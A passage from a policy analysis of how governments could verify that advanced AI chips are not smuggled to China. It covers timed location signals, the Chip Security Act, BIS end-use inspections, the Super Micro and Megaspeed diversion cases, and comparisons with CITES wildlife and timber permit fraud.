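
The 10 million simulated scenarios show that the ranking doesn't depend on one lucky choice of assumptions within the ranges that CSET tried. But they are not observations, and nobody yet has data on how real smugglers respond to timed signals. The result is still plausible, because once the servers are running, checking another thousand chips costs very little, whereas every extra site needs another visit.

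Timed signals could have a good ratio of detections to dollars and still miss most smuggling, because a method that finds only a few diverted chips scores well if it costs almost nothing. Feldgoise himself says the method has serious limitations and that it is impossible to know how much smuggling it would deter. CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets all four criteria, with physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

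### The Chip Security Act

Congress has spent a year and a half on a bill that would require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of the House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced would have required advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

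Later drafts gave the government more time and more choice. The original deadline was 180 days after enactment. By August 2025, a version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year, but still specified a mechanism that "permits location verification". The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed another version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its text, which requires a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". The Commerce Department chooses from about four options, including periodic on-site audits, so it could comply without using signal timing. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) filed in June begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for companies to adopt them.

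In July, a news report posted by Senator Banks' office (*Tech*, 2026) said the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would include the Act and two other chip measures. As of early December 2026, the Act is still not law. Negotiators are working on the defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and Rehman expected the final text this month.

The Commerce Department could act before the one-year limit. If it took the full year and smuggling continued at Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, another 480,000 H100-equivalents would reach China. The March text covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer, so it appears to exclude chips already installed abroad until someone moves them.

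### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, it and other industry groups had asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before legislating.

Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Foster said in November that company representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. His account would be weak evidence on its own, because he sponsors the bill, he is describing a conversation, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

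Nvidia's own products make it more believable that individual chips can be identified and located. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can use to prove the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress, Nvidia said it would require the tool at neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that BIS audits use its records. Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips.

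Chip location checks are now hard to dismiss as infeasible, but they can more fairly be called untested. The 100,000 chips are around 1 per cent of the world's AI chips and belong to customers, most of whom had agreed to take part. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia wouldn't tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling. The new requirement applies to neoclouds, but not to the distributors and trading firms that handle chips before they are installed.

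A proper test would be fairly cheap. BIS could arrange with a few willing operators to move some chips without telling the people running the location checks, take others offline and leave the rest alone. The results would show how many moved chips the system detected and how many false alarms it raised. Neither side of the debate has those numbers. CITES members adopted caviar labels before they had comparable evidence and got their first good test years later, so the lack of a trial isn't a conclusive reason to wait, but it does seem a good reason to run one during the year that the bill allows.

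### Back doors and privacy

In 2025, after the bill was introduced, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors (hidden ways in) or kill switches (means of disabling a chip remotely) and that both were bad ideas. The company worries that foreign customers won't distinguish a location check from a back door and may buy from Huawei instead.

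A timed signal doesn't need a back door or a kill switch. The reply shows which chip sent it, how long it took to arrive and that the chip was running, but not what the chip was computing or its exact position. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that the method protects privacy without enabling government surveillance. It adds that BIS could approve more exports if it could check where chips went, which would help American companies compete.

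The security objection is stronger than the surveillance one. Mark Dalton argues in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that the Act would give hackers new points at which to try to break in, and that putting it in the defence bill has limited debate. Any chip that must answer an outside server needs extra software and a network path, and either could have flaws even if nobody intends a back door. Military and other sensitive users often keep their computers off outside networks. Physical inspection would suit those users better, and the March text does not rule it out.

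Privacy also depends on who runs the servers. A competitor who saw a log of which chips are on, and when, could learn a good deal about how fast a company is expanding. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf might prefer that an independent auditor run the servers, rather than Nvidia or the US government. The auditor could keep the full log and send BIS only the serial numbers of chips that had failed a check.

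### A location is not a user

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a location check can't show who is using a chip. A registry can't show this either, and the rule on remote access deals with rental separately. Knowing which chips have moved to Shenzhen is still useful, because they are out of BIS's reach there. A Chinese company that rents chips in Singapore, by contrast, can lose access to them if BIS acts against the data centre.

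BIS now licenses some H200s for Chinese buyers, so a location in China doesn't prove diversion either. If a timed signal showed that an H200 was in Hong Kong, BIS would have to match the chip's serial number to a licence before it knew whether anyone had broken the law.

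## Do inspections and end-use checks catch false claims?

An inspector in a data centre can check several things that a timed signal can't. The simplest is whether the goods exist and are at the declared address. The inspector can also test whether they match the invoice or are cheaper lookalikes, and can return later to see whether they are still there. Confirming that the buyer uses them as declared is hardest, because a server looks the same whoever rents it.

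A buyer can pass one inspection or end-use check and fail a later one. Epoch AI describes a $120 million order of 2,400 chips that was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but it still counts the chips as smuggled. US authorities have also found companies removing chips from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

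### Who does the checking?

Chemical regulators have the legal authority to inspect firms because those firms are in their own country. Under the EU's Regulation 273/2004, anyone supplying ephedrine, acetic anhydride or another tightly controlled precursor must get a signed declaration of how the customer will use it. Officials can enter the premises of suppliers and users to look for irregularities. A front company can sign a false declaration, but inspectors then have a specific claim to check.

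Inspectors have to calculate whether a customer used a chemical as claimed, because the chemical is used up in the process. Suppose a factory starts the year with 10 tonnes of acetic anhydride, buys 100 and ends with 15. It should have used 95 tonnes, and its records should show that it made about as much cellulose acetate as 95 tonnes would yield. If the process normally wastes a few per cent, an inspector would struggle to tell a stolen tonne from a wasted one. Chips are easier to check in this respect, since a company that bought 1,000 should still be able to show an inspector nearly all of them.

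CITES officials inspect wildlife at ports and on breeding farms. A port officer can see that a snake is a green python, the species listed on the permit. But Waller and Lichtschein (2015), in *An assessment of the impact of the pet trade*, reported that no technique was available to distinguish a wild green python from a farm-bred one. A claim that a python was farm-bred therefore has to be checked at the farm, and the importing country relies on the exporting country's officials to do it.

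BIS officers work abroad, where they depend on the buyer and the host government to cooperate. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General describes the procedure in *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). A BIS specialist picks a transaction from shipping records, licences and intelligence reports, then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer visits and recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or couldn't be found.

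### BIS's checks in numbers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before BIS had decided on a licence. Export control officers stationed abroad did about 88 per cent of all checks, or roughly 1,620, up from just over 1,400 the year before. There were 11 of these officers in 2025, according to a House bill summarised on congress.wiki, so each did nearly three checks a week on average, often in several countries. The bill would require at least 20 officers.

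The best recent figures on results concern Russia and Belarus. Of 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 544 favourable (80 per cent), 38 unfavourable (6 per cent) and 94 unverified (14 per cent). The unverified cases include refusals, buyers that had disappeared and goods that officers couldn't trace. In one case, a company supposedly receiving goods in Hong Kong didn't answer BIS and had no premises there.

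BIS's checks clearly find some bad buyers, and BIS argues that a failure rate of almost 20 per cent shows that they work. Because BIS chooses transactions that it considers risky, the rate does not measure how common bad buyers are in general. Without a random sample for comparison, nobody can tell how good the choices are either. The Inspector General's staff found that most of the specialists they interviewed did not know about or use BIS's guidance on choosing high-risk shipments. The State Department runs similar checks on arms exports, and just under a third of those it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. That rate has the same limitation if officials chose those cases for their risk.

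The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 642 post-shipment checks against 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, or about one check for every 14,600 exports. This ratio makes coverage look worse than it is. As BIS pointed out about a similar comparison for Russia, most US exports are outside its jurisdiction, and many others, such as farm goods, pose little risk. The figures don't separate AI chips from other exports.

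BIS's handling of the 642 checks is more worrying. BIS had left 99 of them open for months or years, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Another 13 checks had unsatisfactory results, but BIS had not put the Chinese companies on the watch list that triggers closer scrutiny of future licence applications. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because BIS's computer system doesn't alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS disputed the finding that its enforcement was inadequate but accepted both of the auditors' recommendations.

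The US export filings that BIS uses to choose targets also leave out servers shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries should help, because each application names a buyer whom BIS can visit.

### Could the seller really have produced that many?

A capacity check tests whether a producer or buyer could plausibly handle the declared volume. One example is comparing a cloud company's chip order with its power supply. Wildlife officials can likewise check whether a breeding farm could produce the number of animals it declares.

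Collectors prize green pythons, but Indonesia protects wild ones and allows exports only of captive-bred snakes. In captivity a female lays about one clutch of 10 to 30 eggs a year, so a farm that exports 2,000 young pythons annually needs at least 67 laying females, even if every clutch has 30 eggs and they all hatch. If an inspector finds only 20, most of the snakes must have come from somewhere else.

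For *Wildlife laundering through breeding farms* (2011), Lyons and Natusch surveyed wildlife traders in three provinces of eastern Indonesia between August 2009 and April 2011. They recorded 4,227 green pythons that people had illegally taken from the wild, and traced snakes from the point of capture to breeding farms in Jakarta that were preparing them for export. From the traders' estimates of how many they collected each month, Lyons and Natusch calculated that collectors took at least 5,337 a year, and concluded that at least 80 per cent of exported green pythons were wild-caught.

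The tracing is strong evidence of laundering, but the 80 per cent figure is less certain. In Waller and Lichtschein's breakdown by area, a single trader on the island of Biak accounted for 3,831 of the recorded snakes. The other areas make up almost half of the yearly estimate, although the researchers saw only 398 snakes there.

The total number of exports is uncertain too. If 5,337 snakes are 80 per cent of exports, Indonesia exported about 6,700 a year. But Waller and Lichtschein put recorded imports at about 4,000 a year and suspect that higher export figures include quotas that exporters never used. Collectors took more snakes than were recorded as imports, so some must have died, stayed in Indonesia or left the country unrecorded. A large share of the "farm-bred" snakes was probably wild, but the figures are too uncertain to tell whether it was 60 or 90 per cent.

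TRAFFIC, a group that monitors wildlife trade, came closer than Lyons and Natusch to measuring what the farms could produce, by visiting every registered reptile breeder in Indonesia. In *Wildlife trade from ASEAN to EU*, it concluded that most of the companies did not appear to be breeding most of the species in commercial quantities. Indonesia sets quotas for its farms using biological parameters, which Janssen and Chng (2021) examined in *Biological parameters used in setting captive-breeding quotas for Indonesia’s breeding facilities*. A quota that assumes too many eggs per female would leave room for wild snakes to be passed off as farmed, much as Romania's inflated estimate left room for traffickers' ephedrine.

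After examining 139 eggshells from five python species, Lyons and Natusch also proposed that farms hand in one shell for each snake they export, a check that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate. Farms that launder wild snakes have few shells to hand in, unlike real breeders, who have plenty. The equivalent for a data centre is probably its electricity bill, because running thousands of chips takes a lot of electricity.

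### Super Micro and Megaspeed

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to the indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, the Southeast Asian company that bought the servers "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities it ordered. The company allegedly sent most of the servers on to China through brokers.

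Super Micro's compliance staff seem to have had suspicions. As the orders grew, they put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the defendants responded by arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which made the buyer appear to have enough data centre space. If so, the compliance team rightly checked whether the buyer had the space, but relied on evidence from the people it was investigating. A call to the landlord or the power company might have exposed the false leases.

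Two inspections then failed to expose the alleged scheme. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A Commerce Department officer inspected servers that December. Prosecutors say that both times the inspectors saw non-working substitutes, and that the real servers had already gone to China.

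One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea makes the prosecutors' account more credible but doesn't establish what the others did. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

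The buyer's claim that it was storing the servers alone deserved attention, because companies buy AI servers to use them and the machines lose value quickly as newer models come out. If the 2,107 servers had been running at 10 kilowatts each, they would have drawn about 21 megawatts, a load the power company could have confirmed.

The Megaspeed case began with a similar mismatch, when US officials noticed that the Singaporean company had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres could hold, according to Tom's Hardware. Thairath explains that Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to count 136,000 imported chips, whereas Nvidia found about 86,000.

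A landlord's records show roughly how BIS could compare Megaspeed's power supply with its chip count. After the US investigation began, a Malaysian data centre operator ended Megaspeed's contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts to another tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. An H200 needs about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 68.4 megawatts could run about 55,000 of them. All 136,000 chips would have needed at least 170 megawatts, and probably more, because over half were Blackwells, which use more power. Megaspeed had other sites, so BIS would have had to add up the power at all of them before drawing a conclusion.

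Even then, the total wouldn't have proved that chips were diverted to China. A company can buy chips before it has the power to run them, and Nvidia now says substantially all of Megaspeed's missing chips were in other warehouses. A failed capacity check is still a good reason to hold the next shipment and ask where the last one is.

### How many chips should an inspector check?

An inspector doesn't need to look at every chip. If 5 per cent of a company's chips are missing, a chip picked at random has a 95 per cent chance of being present. The chance that 59 such chips are all present is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times:

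0.95^59 ≈ 0.049

If 5 per cent of chips are missing, 59 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent are missing, the inspector needs 299 checks for the same chance, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the missing share.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of chips, so 59 random checks work about as well for a million chips as for ten thousand. If about 37 per cent of chips were missing, as in the first Megaspeed count, ten random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. BIS could do 299 random chip checks a year by redirecting about a sixth of its current checks, although they would take longer because the chips would be scattered over many sites.

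The arithmetic depends on conditions that often don't hold:

- The inspector needs a full list of the chips that should be there, which BIS's shipment records don't provide.
- The inspector has to choose the chips, and the holder must not learn which ones in time to fill the gaps.
- The missing chips have to be scattered. If someone sold whole eight-chip servers, checking all eight chips in one server says little more than checking one, so the inspector needs to visit 59 servers.
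- The inspector has to recognise a substitute. If nine out of ten substitutes pass, a 5 per cent shortfall looks like 0.5 per cent and the inspector needs about 600 checks. If every substitute passes, no sample is large enough. Super Micro's team counted 2,107 servers, and prosecutors say that didn't help.

A chip may also be missing for an innocent reason, such as a repair. At the repair rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 299 checks against a year-old list would turn up one or two absent chips at an honest company. A clean result only limits how many chips are likely to be missing. If 40,000 of a million chips (4 per cent) were gone, 59 checks would still have about a 9 per cent chance of finding none missing.

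### Unannounced visits, video and mailed chips

Avellar and Grunewald assess several kinds of inspection in their IAPS report. The Super Micro allegations are a strong argument for unannounced inspections, because someone who knows the date can prepare. BIS normally gives notice because it needs access. It could make consent to unannounced inspections a condition of a licence, but the host government would also have to agree. CSET's simulation found inspections less cost-effective than timed signals, so BIS would probably reserve inspections for large or suspicious buyers.

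Inspectors would need to do more than read labels, even on unannounced visits. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works, looking for signs of tampering and checking the identities of the company's representatives against names submitted beforehand. An electronic identity check would expose substitutes that can't be switched on.

BIS could also inspect by video, which is cheaper. It could install fixed cameras, as nuclear inspectors do, or have the company's staff carry a camera through the building and follow an auditor's instructions. Fixed cameras are the only kind of inspection that can watch the equipment between visits. Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera in view of another, so that tampering with one would be recorded. But cameras show only the cabinets, not the chips inside them, and someone could replace the feed with AI-generated video. The specialised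 cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not sold commercially.

A guided walkthrough is harder to fake, because the auditor can make unpredictable requests, such as to open a particular server. It needs little equipment and suits a quick follow-up when a chip stops reporting its location. But it shows the site only on that day, and the auditor can't touch anything.

Having operators mail in randomly selected chips solves that problem, since embassy staff can test the chip itself. BIS could lend the operator a replacement from a reserve stock to keep it running. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high diversion risk, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, and requiring a well-known courier to make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else.

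The method is best at finding large losses, which a request for ten chips would probably expose. Finding a 5 per cent loss takes 59 chips, worth nearly $1.8 million at $30,000 each, and few operators would willingly send that many by post within 48 hours.

| Method | Do the goods exist? | Are they the declared goods? | Have they stayed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announced visit | Yes | Only if the inspector tests some | Until that day, unless someone brought them back |
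| Unannounced visit | Yes | Only if the inspector tests some | Until that day |
| Fixed cameras | Probably | No | Yes, for whole cabinets |
| Guided walkthrough | Probably | Only with an electronic test | Until that day |
| Mailed chips | Yes, for the sample | Yes, if staff test them | Probably, for the sample |

All of these methods can miss sites that nobody has declared. Until the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting facilities one by one, and it missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. It later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. BIS would have the same problem if it inspected only the data centres that buyers declared, since the chips might be in an undeclared warehouse.

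None of the methods in the table shows who is using the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose finding this out by auditing how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective. They give a low rating to the cheaper option of comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. Auditing customers would be more intrusive than counting servers, but BIS needs that information to enforce its new rule on remote access.

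## How do valid permits come to cover illegal goods?

Inspectors usually compare goods with a document. If the goods match its description, the comparison won't reveal other false statements in it, such as that an ape was born in captivity or that a server is for a cloud company in Malaysia.

In the wildlife trade, the false claim is usually about where an animal came from or when someone cut down a tree. In the chemical and chip trades, it is usually about who will use the goods. Before signing a permit, an official can in principle check a claim about the past, but a promise about future use is much harder to check.

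Wildlife dealers get papers for illegal goods in four main ways:

- They forge a permit or alter a real one.
- They pay an official to issue a permit that contains a false claim.
- They ship the goods first and get a permit afterwards.
- They use a true permit twice, or get permits for more goods than they legally have.

Forgery is the easiest kind of permit fraud to expose, because the supposed issuer can confirm that the permit is fake, as Libya did with the import permit for ephedrine. But asking the issuer doesn't help if the issuer is part of the fraud.

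### Apes from farms that didn't exist

Guinea exported at least 104 chimpanzees and 10 gorillas to China between 2007 and 2011, according to official trade reports cited in Mongabay's *Calls for CITES to address the corruption fueling the illegal wildlife* (2016). The permits listed the apes as captive-bred, but the animals came from the wild. Both species are in CITES Appendix I, which bans commercial imports, but CITES treats an Appendix I animal as if it were in Appendix II if a farm bred it for commercial purposes. Traders could therefore get around the ban by claiming that an ape was captive-bred.

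The 114 apes covered by the claim were worth about $3 million, based on prices in China. The coordinator of the UN's Great Apes Survival Partnership told Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, that a chimpanzee cost around $25,000 there and a gorilla around $40,000.

The numbers alone should have raised doubts. Pick-upau's *Apes Swing into CITES* reports that investigators counted 2 chimpanzees in 2007, 8 in 2008, 29 in 2009 and 61 in 2010. Even if each female gave birth every four years, a farm would need about 240 females to produce 61 young a year.

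The CITES Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, noticed the exports in late 2010 and asked to visit. Guinea didn't agree until the treaty's Standing Committee took up the matter in August 2011. CITES's *Great apes exported from Guinea to China from 2009 to 2011* (2014) describes the Secretariat's visit that September. The team found that Guinea had never had commercial captive breeding of any CITES-listed species. It asked for copies of every permit issued since 2009 and received 126, including one for two bonobos bound for Armenia. None covered a chimpanzee or a gorilla, although about 100 had left the country in 2009 and 2010.

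China said it had approved each import only after Guinea's CITES office confirmed in writing that the export permit was valid. If so, either officials in Guinea vouched for permits they had kept out of their records, or someone else replied while posing as them. Corruption among the officials seems more likely, and Guinean police arrested a former head of the office in 2015. China would have learned more by asking for the farm's name and address, then having someone from outside that office visit it.

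After the visit, the Secretariat warned all CITES members about Guinean permits, and China stopped importing listed species from Guinea. In 2013, the Standing Committee recommended suspending commercial trade with Guinea. China still regarded the ape imports as legal. When a permit is found to be fraudulent after the animals have arrived, the importing country's law determines what happens next.

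### Rosewood permits that came late or covered too much

The best-known case of permits issued after shipment involves Nigerian rosewood. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in 2017 that Chinese customs had held more than 1.4 million logs, worth about $300 million, because they lacked CITES papers. Nigerian officials then issued about 4,000 permits, and China released the wood. The minister who signed the permits denied any fraud. In 2018 the CITES Standing Committee recommended that members stop trading the species with Nigeria.

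By the time officials signed the permits, it was too late to prevent the felling or inspect the logs before they left. Refusing would have left traders with $300 million of wood they couldn't sell, which put officials under far more pressure to sign than if the trees had still been standing.

A legal exception can cover more goods than it was meant to, as happened with Guinea's rosewood. In 2021 the CITES Standing Committee let Guinea sell a stockpile of up to 14,000 cubic metres despite the trade suspension. Each shipment needed a pre-Convention certificate, which states that the wood dates from before CITES covered the species. Guinea counted 12,882 cubic metres in the stockpile. It then issued more than 350 certificates for over 20,000 cubic metres in 2022 and 2023, at least 55 per cent more than it had counted, according to CITES's *Application of Article XIII in Guinea* (2025).

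Guinean officials said many of the certificates were no longer valid, but they never sent the Secretariat a list. They could have been right about some, since certificates, like export permits for python skins, don't show how much was shipped. But photographs from China showed grey or nearly black logs alongside redder ones, which were probably cut more recently. The Secretariat also found that a significant amount of wood had gone to China without any valid certificate.

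Guinea's environment minister suspended the two officials who ran the CITES office, and the government planned to bring back 422 containers of illegal timber from China. The original deal had also given the ministry a reason to approve more wood, because the ministry was due 40 per cent of the proceeds for conservation. By the time of the Secretariat's report, none of that money had reached the conservation budget.

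### Front companies, free zones and tablets

A trafficker who wants a precursor can set up a front company, a business that looks legitimate but exists to buy for someone else. Once it has an address, a bank account and perhaps a licence, it can place real orders. A trafficker can also order in the name of an established company without its knowledge. A phone call to the established company would expose the false order, but a front company will confirm its own.

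A company's licence doesn't show whether its customers are honest. The Washington Post's *China’s chemical exports to Myanmar fuel meth crisis in Asia-Pacific* reports that investigators found dozens of licensed Chinese companies openly selling the ingredients of methamphetamine precursors online.

Free trade zones make orders harder to follow. These are areas, often beside ports, where companies can store, repackage and re-export goods without paying import duty, usually with fewer customs checks. For example, a trading company could buy a drum of acetic anhydride that arrived in a zone with accurate papers, repackage the chemical and send it on as cleaning fluid. The original papers wouldn't show where the chemical went next.

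The 1988 convention requires governments to police free zones at least as strictly as the rest of their territory, but the zones are still a weak point. The International Narcotics Control Board's *Precursors and chemicals frequently used in the illicit manufacture of narcotic drugs* (2024) describes an operation to make governments more aware of the risk.

More specific customs declarations would help officers with some of these shipments. McAllister and Holt propose in *Strengthening Global Customs to Prevent Chemical Diversion* that declarations include each chemical's CAS number, a unique identifier that chemists already use. An officer could then tell a controlled chemical from an ordinary one under the same customs code. An exporter could still write the wrong number, so officers would have to test some drums.

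Traffickers who extract their precursors from medicines, as the group supplied by the Romanian company did, can do without false papers. The medicines may fall outside the international controls on the raw chemical, and an exporter can truthfully declare a shipment of cold tablets even when the buyer wants them only for their ingredients. Officials would have to check sales volumes to notice the diversion, because a company that sells far more tablets than the local population could use probably has other customers.

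### Three routes into China

C4ADS, the research group that identified the 50 diverted shipments in open trade records, mapped three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China: direct purchases by universities and research institutes, shipment through other Asian countries, and imports by a company whose ownership is unclear.

For the university route, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (C4ADS, 2026) reports at least 56 restricted chips in Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. They were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were often part of large orders for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. In one contract, a state telecommunications institute bought four A100s from a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

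The contracts are good evidence of who buys restricted chips, but they don't always show that the chips were smuggled. China could legally import A100s until 2022 and A800s until late 2023, so a reseller may be selling old stock. A dealer with a smuggled A100 can also claim that it is old stock, much as a timber dealer can say that a newly cut log came from the old stockpile. Some examples are also weaker than others. Shanghai Maritime University, for instance, asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract.

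Other records suggest the network of buyers and sellers is much larger. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for WireScreen, which sells data used to screen customers. He traced 374 organisations, including military units, universities, shell companies and commercial middlemen.

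The 50 shipments went to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth an average of $268,000 each, enough to buy about nine chips at $30,000 apiece. A small reseller could easily handle an order that size, and it would hardly stand out in a distributor's accounts.

The third route involves far more chips, but the evidence of diversion is less direct. Kondi describes a network of owners behind Megaspeed, some of whom may have ties to China. The company had reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by 2025, over 300 times the value of the 50 shipments. Hidden ownership makes it hard for a seller to know who it is selling to, but it doesn't prove that chips moved to China.

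### What can a customer check establish?

Sellers are supposed to look into their customers before a sale. Avellar and Grunewald describe the usual check as mostly collecting documents on the company's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and accounts. For risky sales, they propose that exporters also identify the directors and ultimate owners, and screen everyone against US lists of restricted companies. Software can do much of this, but it will miss a hidden owner who isn't in its database.

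BIS guidance treats certain facts as "red flags", such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business. A seller who sees one has to ask questions, and can't avoid that duty by telling sales staff not to find out about such facts.

Megaspeed's public filings gave several reasons to question the company. It changed its name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its current owner, Swiftdata, was set up only that October, and the same two people are the only listed officers of both companies. Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023. A year later its assets had grown from $33 million to $3 billion, although its cash flow statement showed less than $1 million going into investments.

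Nvidia's lawyer nevertheless said its review found no red flags, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). Together, these facts should have led Nvidia to find out who was paying and who ultimately owned the company, though Nvidia's view has some merit. A new cloud company has to buy chips before it can rent them out, so it may well have no revenue, and suppliers or lenders may pay for the equipment at first. The 2024 accounts would also have come too late for the early sales.

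US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia later stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead its chip audit, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

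In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Sellers can now find those names with a simple search. But a name is easy to replace, so sellers also need to check whether the people behind a new company ran a listed one.

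Even a perfect customer check covers only the first buyer, at the time of sale. Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what a reseller does unless they know the reseller plans to divert the chips. BIS can fine a foreign reseller, but it may struggle to see the company's records, and prosecutors may have to extradite the reseller's managers.

Checking the buyer at every sale would help, but a smuggler needs only one careless or dishonest reseller. Even if a distributor and two resellers all check their buyers properly, the last buyer can still resell the chips to someone in Shenzhen without checking them. BIS could at least require the large distributors, which are few and already keep sales records, to report which resellers received which chips.

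False statements can also give a foreign government a reason to act. Singapore says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does act against fraud. AsiaOne reports that Singapore has charged four people with chip fraud in an unrelated case. Requiring a written statement about the end user may therefore be useful even if smugglers lie on it, because the lie can be a crime in a country where the resale isn't.

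### Who had a reason to refuse?

In most of these cases, the person approving the trade had little reason to say no. Guinea's ministry was due a share of the timber money, and a chip seller loses revenue when it rejects a customer. Anyone selling permits has even less reason to refuse. A regulator can change this by penalizing approvals that turn out to be wrong, or by giving the decision to someone who earns nothing from the sale.

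Failure to check permits with the issuer is a smaller part of the explanation. China did check the ape permits, and Chinese customs stopped the Nigerian logs. Checks worked better when officials used a source with no stake in the answer. For Guinea's rosewood, the Secretariat compared the inventory with information from China's CITES authority and the company that shipped the logs. A carrier knows how much it carried and usually earns its fee whether or not the certificates are accurate. For chips, BIS can ask a carrier or landlord, but it can't expect Chinese officials to help as they did with the rosewood.

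The number of middlemen matters most for chemicals and chips, because each resale can pass the goods to someone who didn't make the original promise. In the ape trade, one false claim on the permit was enough, even without a long chain of middlemen.

### Would electronic permits help?

CITES is encouraging its members to replace paper permits with electronic ones. An official issues the permit in a database, and customs officers in the other country look it up instead of trusting a printed copy. If officers in both countries also record what passes through, the system can subtract each shipment from the permitted amount.

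| Problem | Would an electronic permit stop it? | What would still be necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forged permit | Yes, if the importing country checks the database | Secure accounts for officials |
| Permit bought from an official | No | An outside check of the claim |
| Permit issued after shipment | Only if the system blocks late permits or the importer rejects them | A reliable departure date |
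| Permit used twice | Yes, if customs officers record each use | Connected systems in both countries |
| Permits for more than the legal stock | Yes, if the system enforces a fixed limit | An honest count, and marks on the goods |
| False promise about the buyer or use | No | Checks after delivery |

Guinea's rosewood certificates covered an average of about 57 cubic metres each, so a system with a limit of 12,882 cubic metres would have refused further certificates after about 225. But the commission in charge of the exports claimed that the count was wrong and the stock was really 14,000 cubic metres. An official who could raise the limit could have kept issuing certificates, although the database would at least have recorded the change. The system also couldn't have stopped someone from loading fresh logs under one of the first 225 certificates.

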